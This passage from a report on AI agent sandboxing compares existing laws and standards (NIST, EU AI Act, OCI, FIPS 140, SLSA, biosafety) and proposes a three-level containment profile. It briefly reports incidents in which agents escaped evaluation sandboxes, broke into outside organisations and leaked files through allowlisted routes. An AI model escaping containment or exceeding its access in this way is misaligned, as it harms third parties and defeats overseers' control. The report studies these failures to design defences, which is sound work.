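| Frontier Model Forum's brief | No | No | Suggests inputs, rationale and approvals for the future | Calls for common methods |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Container, as advice | No | General advice to log tool calls | No |
| AARM | No | Points at which to intercept actions | Receipt for each action | Minimum requirements for compliance |

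AARM's row is the fullest, which shows that an independent author can write checkable requirements for agents without waiting for a large standards body. But AARM is a specification for authorizing actions, so a supplier could meet it and still run every approved command with the user's full permissions. It also needs adopters, and it has much less institutional weight than anything from NIST.

By contrast, the October practices come from three agencies with great influence on security practice and deal with containment directly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the NIST AI consortium's task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment gave feedback on them. But a supplier could honestly claim to follow them with quite weak isolation, because they call for single-use infrastructure and a strict allowlist only "where possible".

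The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standardized benchmarks or methods for adversarial testing, so a buyer who wants a tested sandbox in 2026 has to specify the test in the contract.

### Laws and the White House accord

The EU AI Act applies to sandboxes through a general security duty. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider that let an agent break out of an evaluation and into another company's systems could have trouble showing that it had met these duties. The duties apply to the model's provider and don't govern how a laptop owner confines a coding agent.

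The EU's code of practice, which providers can sign to help show compliance, lists sandboxes around the model, such as virtual machines, among its security measures against insider threats. These measures also cover models that try to copy themselves out. The code is more explicit about isolation than the American documents, but only for this kind of threat, and it includes no test of whether the virtual machine contains the model.

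The American state measures are mostly about who does the checking. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. In their 2025 versions, California's SB 813 would have had the state recognize private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither California bill contained a containment rule. SB 813 could have affected sandboxes if a certifying body had chosen to require them, and AB 1405 wouldn't have affected them. The Illinois audits can cover sandboxes as part of a developer's general safety measures, but how closely an auditor examines a sandbox will depend on what the auditor can measure it against. With no agreed standard, that may be the developer's own documents, which would be easy to satisfy if they promised little.

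The White House accord of 29 September is similar. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord could cover sandboxes only as one of those internal controls. It is voluntary, so a signatory with a weak sandbox would risk embarrassment but not a penalty under the accord.

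### Why identity and tool protocols are ahead

The identity tenets can build on OAuth and MCP, technical specifications that a developer can implement correctly or incorrectly, while the October containment practices are advice with no underlying specification. Containment isn't far behind by date, since NIST published the October practices eleven days before the identity tenets.

One likely reason is that identity and tool protocols have to work between companies. A token from one company is useless unless another company's service accepts it, and a tool server needs clients that can call it. But a company can run a sandbox without anyone outside knowing how it works. NIST's stated reasons for starting its initiative, mainly interoperability and adoption, fit this explanation.

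Identity also had established organizations ready to take part. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the protocols NIST wants to reuse, answered NIST's request for information through a group of identity practitioners. It warned that the infrastructure agents depend on is still maturing. Sandboxing has strong open-source projects but no comparable organization with a long history of writing specifications for it.

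A third reason is that many security experts regard sandboxing as a solved problem. The Frontier Model Forum describes the execution environment as well suited to conventional controls, and its open questions include identity, monitoring and testing methods but not isolation. This view is partly reasonable, because virtual machines and network filters are much older than agents. But the incidents of 2026 came largely from how people had configured and connected these tools, and existing frameworks leave most of those choices to the operator.

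Containment is also harder to standardize as a single requirement, because laptops, hosted services and laboratories need different isolation levels. A standards body could specify a level for each setting, and NIST's overlays are designed for such tailoring, but the volume on agents is scheduled last.

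## Drafting a norm that can be checked

A buyer who wants a containment standard for agents today has to write one. Standards already exist for containers, cryptography, software builds and dangerous microbes, and they have been in use long enough for their gaps to be known.

### Containers: a shared interface with no minimum strength

Docker dominated the container software market in 2014. That December its rival CoreOS released a competing engine, and the industry looked likely to split, as eWeek's *Open Container Initiative Specifications Reach 1.0 Milestone* (2017) recounts. Docker and other companies founded the Open Container Initiative (OCI) in June 2015, and Docker donated its specifications and their accompanying code, according to Chainguard's *What is the Open Container Initiative?*. Version 1.0 of the runtime and image specifications followed in July 2017. Starting from a working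 design probably helped, as did customers' demand for images that would run anywhere. Agent developers have open components to start from, such as Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, but no supplier is dominant enough for its design to become the standard.

Checking whether a product meets a norm can take little work. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Certified* sets out a process in which a supplier runs the tests and publishes every step and result. Members of a working group may then try to reproduce the results, but no company may review its own product. Suppliers must pass before they can use the OCI trademarks.

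The tests took years to become thorough. Until this year, the suite for registries, the servers that store container images, stopped at the first error and gave a pass or fail for only four broad groups of functions. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Distribution Spec Conformance Redesign* (2026) describes a rewritten suite that reports on each function separately and gains a new test whenever a real product breaks in an unexpected way. The OCI expects it to find faults that the old suite missed. Supercontainers, a container working group, complains in an undated discussion note that nobody can evaluate conformance for anything except registries. The OCI offers test tools for runtimes and images, so the complaint may be about how complete they are.

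None of these tests measures isolation. A certified runtime has to create, start, stop and delete a container correctly, and it can do that on the host's kernel or inside a virtual machine. Agent Sandbox on Kubernetes has the same gap.

### Cryptography: laboratories, levels and a long queue

FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds keys. It has four levels. For physical security, the second requires tampering to leave visible signs, and the third requires the module to react when someone opens it. NIST states that US federal agencies must use modules that meet the standard, so purchasing power mattered more here than agreement.

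A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's work. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a validation can easily cost $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. In July 2026, 285 modules were in active review and 234 in laboratory testing, according to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

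The certificate applies to one fixed configuration. NIST acknowledges that a security patch can invalidate it, so agencies must choose between a patched module and a validated one. When validation of a new module is late, FedRAMP similarly lets cloud providers keep the old module or adopt the new one early, but they must record either decision as an open vulnerability. NIST tried to shorten the validation queue with interim certificates, but *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, says that these offer less assurance because the review is less rigorous.

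Such a scheme would work less well for a sandbox, because its software, its policy and the model inside it can all change several times before a reviewer opens the file.

### Software builds: levels that name what must be impossible

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build service protects the software it produces. According to Buildkite, a company that sells build software, SLSA grew out of Google's internal practices, and its developers first released it in 2021 in response to the SolarWinds attack. In that attack, intruders hid malicious code in a supplier's official updates.

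SLSA's *Build* page matches each level to a threat. Level 1 requires a record of how a package was built, which catches mistakes but is easy to forge. At Level 2 a hosted service signs the record, so nobody can alter the package afterwards without detection. Level 3 also keeps builds from influencing one another and from reaching the signing key, which guards against tampering during the build.

The scheme spread partly because a project can reach Level 1 without changing its build workflow. A level also covers only one build, not the packages it depends on. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that otherwise every project would have to wait for its suppliers. Version 1.0 dropped the requirements on source code, and version 1.2 brought them back as a separate track so that slow progress on one subject doesn't delay the other.

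In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious package files under TanStack's name. They submitted a proposed change whose code ran with the trusted project's rights and poisoned a cache. When the official release job later loaded that cache, the attackers' code took a publishing token from memory. The files therefore carried genuine signed records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the security company StepSecurity said the records were valid at SLSA Level 3. SLSA (2026) replied that the build service met only Level 2.

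The SLSA project has a reputation to protect, but readers can check its answer against the Level 3 rules. These state that it "MUST NOT be possible" for one build to put false entries in another's cache, which is what the attackers had done. A requirement to use "a secure build service" would have left compliance open to dispute.

The wrong label could spread because SLSA has no universal certification programme. Suppliers can assess themselves or pay an auditor, as Chainguard did when it hired the firm Coalfire (Chainguard's *Proven, not promised*). Level 3 also has a limit that matters for agents. It would have blocked the poisoned cache, but according to SLSA, the setting that let a stranger's code run is outside the framework's scope.

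### Biosafety: containment matched to hazard

US laboratories that handle microbes follow a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first published in 1984. Its four biosafety levels each combine working practices, equipment and building design. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and Level 4 is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause often fatal infections that have no treatment. The level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. The manual recommends Level 2 for routine blood samples that may contain HIV but Level 3 for work with concentrated HIV.

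Laboratories had a reason to agree because their own workers were the first people at risk. The manual itself is advisory, but the NIH added pressure by making its related rules on genetic engineering a condition of funding. Institutions' own safety committees do much of the checking, and federal inspectors visit laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.

A norm for agent sandboxes has to cover what people deliberately let out as well as how strongly the sandbox isolates the agent. In June 2014, staff at a high-containment CDC laboratory sent anthrax samples to laboratories with lower containment, believing they had killed the bacteria. Some may have survived, and dozens of employees were potentially exposed. The walls and air filters had worked, but the samples left in a transfer that staff had approved. Claude Cowork leaked files in much the same way, through a destination on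 its allowlist.

### What an agent norm would have to contain

SLSA's wording is the best model for the levels. Following it, a level would read "No process in the sandbox can connect to an unlisted address, even if it ignores the proxy settings," which a tester can check on any product. A level that read "Uses gVisor" would leave the settings unspecified and exclude better products released later.

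The norm also needs a rule for choosing a level, which could be based on both the agent and the work, as in biosafety. A model is more dangerous when its developer has removed its safeguards, and a mistake does more damage when the agent can change a production database.

Conformance tests should report each property separately, as the new OCI suite does, because an overall pass can hide a missing feature. Every level needs quick checks at start-up, and the higher levels also need attack tests.

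A disclosure sheet would cover facts that a test can't easily reveal. SLSA's *Verifying build platforms* is a useful model. It includes questions about how a service isolates builds, what stops a malicious build from persisting, and how long a compromised environment could stay active. An agent supplier should also list the tools that run outside the sandbox, every service the sandbox can reach, and what each of those services connects to. That list of services would have drawn attention to the package service through which OpenAI's agents escaped. With it, Coder's chief executive would also have had to guess much less when he tried to score that sandbox for TechRadar.

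The minimum log should show which isolation level was actually in use, which policy and rule applied, what the sandbox blocked, and what a component outside the sandbox detected leaving it.

Incident reports have to reach people who can act on them. TanStack learned of its compromise from outside researchers, as InfoQ (2026) reports, and two organisations that Claude models had broken into didn't know until Anthropic told them. A supplier should report every time an agent crosses a stated boundary, whether a user, the model or an attacker caused it. NIST's October definition of a control incident would leave out crossings that began with prompt injection. The first report should go to whoever the agent harmed, and the next to the maintainer of the component that failed, because the same flaw may affect its other users.

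A pass also needs an end date. Validated FIPS 140-3 modules stay on the active list for five years, or two with an interim certificate, according to a notice hosted by HCAI, California's health information department. That is far too long for a sandbox, which may hold several generations of models in that time. A new model or a new outside connection should trigger a retest sooner. A security patch should not suspend the pass, provided the automatic checks still succeed, because that would reward operators for leaving vulnerabilities unpatched.

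### Who could test, and who would pay

For ordinary coding agents, suppliers could run a public test suite and publish the results for competitors to reproduce. The Open Container Initiative took its registry conformance process from Kubernetes, whose programme covers dozens of distributions at each minor release, according to *Calling All Registries to Submit OCI Conformance!* (2021). Somebody still has to write and maintain the suite, and the largest agent developers could fund that work through a foundation at little cost to themselves.

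A hosted service needs an outside tester, and the operator can pass the cost on to its customers. A laboratory that depends on the operator for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Under FIPS 140, a government reviewer checks the laboratory's work, but reviewing every report creates the queue. Retesting a random sample would keep laboratories careful and require far fewer reviewers.

Offensive cyber evaluations are the hardest to staff. Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute both had containment failures in 2026, even though both specialize in testing models. The model's developer should pay for the containment test, because the evaluation serves its product and a failure harms third parties. A separate body should choose the tester.

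### An illustrative three-level profile

The profile below is an illustration written for this report, and no standards body has reviewed it. Level 1 applies to every agent. Level 2 applies if one service runs code for customers who have no reason to trust one another, or if the agent can change a production system. Level 3 applies if the operator has turned off the model's safeguards or asked it to attack software. Each level includes the rules of the one before it, and the rules cover every process the agent can start, including local MCP servers.

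| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | No writes outside the workspace or to the agent's settings; no reads of known key stores | Nothing passes from one customer to another | Nothing the agent wrote runs elsewhere without inspection |
| Network | No connection to an unlisted address, even if a program ignores the proxy | The limit holds even if the agent controls its whole environment | No route to the internet, even through another service |
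| Keys | Only those the user grants one by one | No real keys inside | No keys that work on any outside system, even through a proxy |
| Isolation | May share the host's kernel | Breaking one layer exposes neither the host nor another customer | Breaking any one component still leaves the agent contained |
| Failure | If the sandbox can't start, nothing runs | The operator can stop any sandbox at once | If monitoring stops, the run stops |
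| Exceptions | A person approves each one, and the log shows it | The user can't grant any | Nobody can grant any during a run |
| Tests | Automatic checks at every start | A yearly attack test by an outsider | An attack test before each new model |

**A coding agent on a laptop** falls under Level 1. Codex's default limits on writes and network access come close to meeting it, but its commands can read `~/.ssh`, so it fails the file rule. Claude Code falls further short because its sandbox is off by default. A user who turns it on still has to block reads of key stores and set it to refuse commands when the sandbox can't start. Both products also leave MCP servers outside the sandbox. Except for those servers, Level 1 mostly requires suppliers to change their defaults.

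A hosted service for many customers falls under Level 2. A plain container fails the isolation rule because the host's kernel is its only layer of isolation. A microVM can pass, and gVisor probably can too. To check gVisor, a tester could replace its kernel with a hostile program and see whether the remaining restrictions on that process hold. An E2B microVM would still fail the rule on keys if a customer put a real key in an environment variable. A pass therefore has to apply to a particular deployment and its settings, not to a product.

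**An evaluation of offensive cyber skill** falls under Level 3. The sandbox OpenAI used in July would have failed on its design alone, because its package service had an internet connection. To comply, staff would have had to copy the packages in beforehand. The open connection at Irregular would have failed the first automatic check. A test that needs the live internet, like the UK institute's, can't meet Level 3 and would need its own rules about which systems the agent may touch.

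The profile can require too much for a small task. Suppose a volunteer maintains a small image library, and someone reports a memory bug. She asks her coding agent for a file that triggers the bug so that she can confirm her fix. Because she has asked a model to attack software, the profile requires Level 3, including an attack test before each new model, even though the task is twenty minutes' work on her own code.

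An exemption for people who attack their own software would help her, but a laboratory with a fictional target could claim it too, and in 2026 agents mistook a real website for a fictional target. Another option is to reserve Level 3 for models without their usual safeguards, but that would move her down to Level 1, where a model writing exploits shares a kernel with her personal files. The least bad option is probably a special case at Level 2 that keeps the network closed and requires no outside tester. An offline virtual machine on her laptop would meet it, though that still seems more trouble than the task deserves.

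### Objections to standardizing now

Five of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied have no sandbox of their own, so a standard that every supplier could accept today might require very little. A certificate can also discourage later improvements. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, vendors may put off security improvements because any change breaks the certification.

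Rules about properties reduce this danger, since a supplier can replace the whole mechanism and run the same tests again. Old levels can also expire. The OCI, for example, may retire a version of its certification, normally at least six months after a replacement becomes available. The objection is still a good reason to leave some subjects out of the standard for now. Nobody knows yet which policy language will work best for rules about sequences of events, so a standard that picked one could do real damage. Few people, however, would object to a rule against sandboxes that silently fail to start.

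A second worry is that a standard would push everyone towards the same component, so one flaw would affect them all. This has happened in certified products. ROCA, a flaw disclosed in 2017, let attackers calculate private keys from public ones. It came from one chipmaker's software library and affected laptops, security tokens and Estonia's national identity cards.

Agent sandboxes already share bubblewrap and Seatbelt without any standard, so refusing to write one wouldn't remove the risk that one flaw affects many of them. A norm could make the affected sandboxes easier to find. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, had to train software to work out which certified products a known flaw affects, because the certificates are long, unstructured documents with unclear references to one another. If each sandbox had a disclosure sheet that a program could read, a search would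 find the affected ones. At Level 3, the two layers should also come from different code, because a single flaw could otherwise defeat both.

Good evidence supports the complaint that certificates reward paperwork. ROCA and other critical flaws were found in products with high assurance levels. Janovsky and colleagues say Common Criteria is mainly concerned with how a vendor develops a product, on the assumption that a correct process will usually produce a secure one. *SoK* (2026), by an evaluator who has worked at an accredited laboratory, finds a wide gap between "conformant on paper" and "secure as deployed".

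An agent norm should therefore rely mainly on tests that a customer can repeat on the running sandbox. Suppliers could still tune a product to a fixed test, so the suite has to keep growing and the higher levels need a human or model attacker. The norm would still require some paperwork, including the disclosure sheet, which has no substitute.

Cost is a harder problem. A $200,000 fee means little to OpenAI but could end a two-person project. Janovsky and colleagues list unfairness to poorer vendors among the long-standing criticisms of certification. Level 1 avoids most of this problem if the tests are free and automatic. At Level 2, a small company could rent a sandbox that has already passed and check only its own settings. Level 3 would remain expensive, and some small evaluators would have to rent a facility or stop. That seems acceptable, because the organisations that agents broke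 into in 2026 had no say in the risk.

Octopus Deploy's objection is about scope. It argues that a sandbox means little for a shared agent whose tools are ordinary web services. For an agent that can only look up an order or issue a refund, limits on identity and spending do matter more than a separate kernel, and the profile's isolation rule would add nothing.

Whether a tool runs code isn't always clear from its name. A reporting tool might accept a database query, and some databases let a query start programs on the server. A supplier who claims that the isolation rules don't apply should have to list every tool on the disclosure sheet and show that none of them executes what the model writes. The rules on keys, logs and incidents would still apply, since an agent can misuse an ordinary web service without running code.
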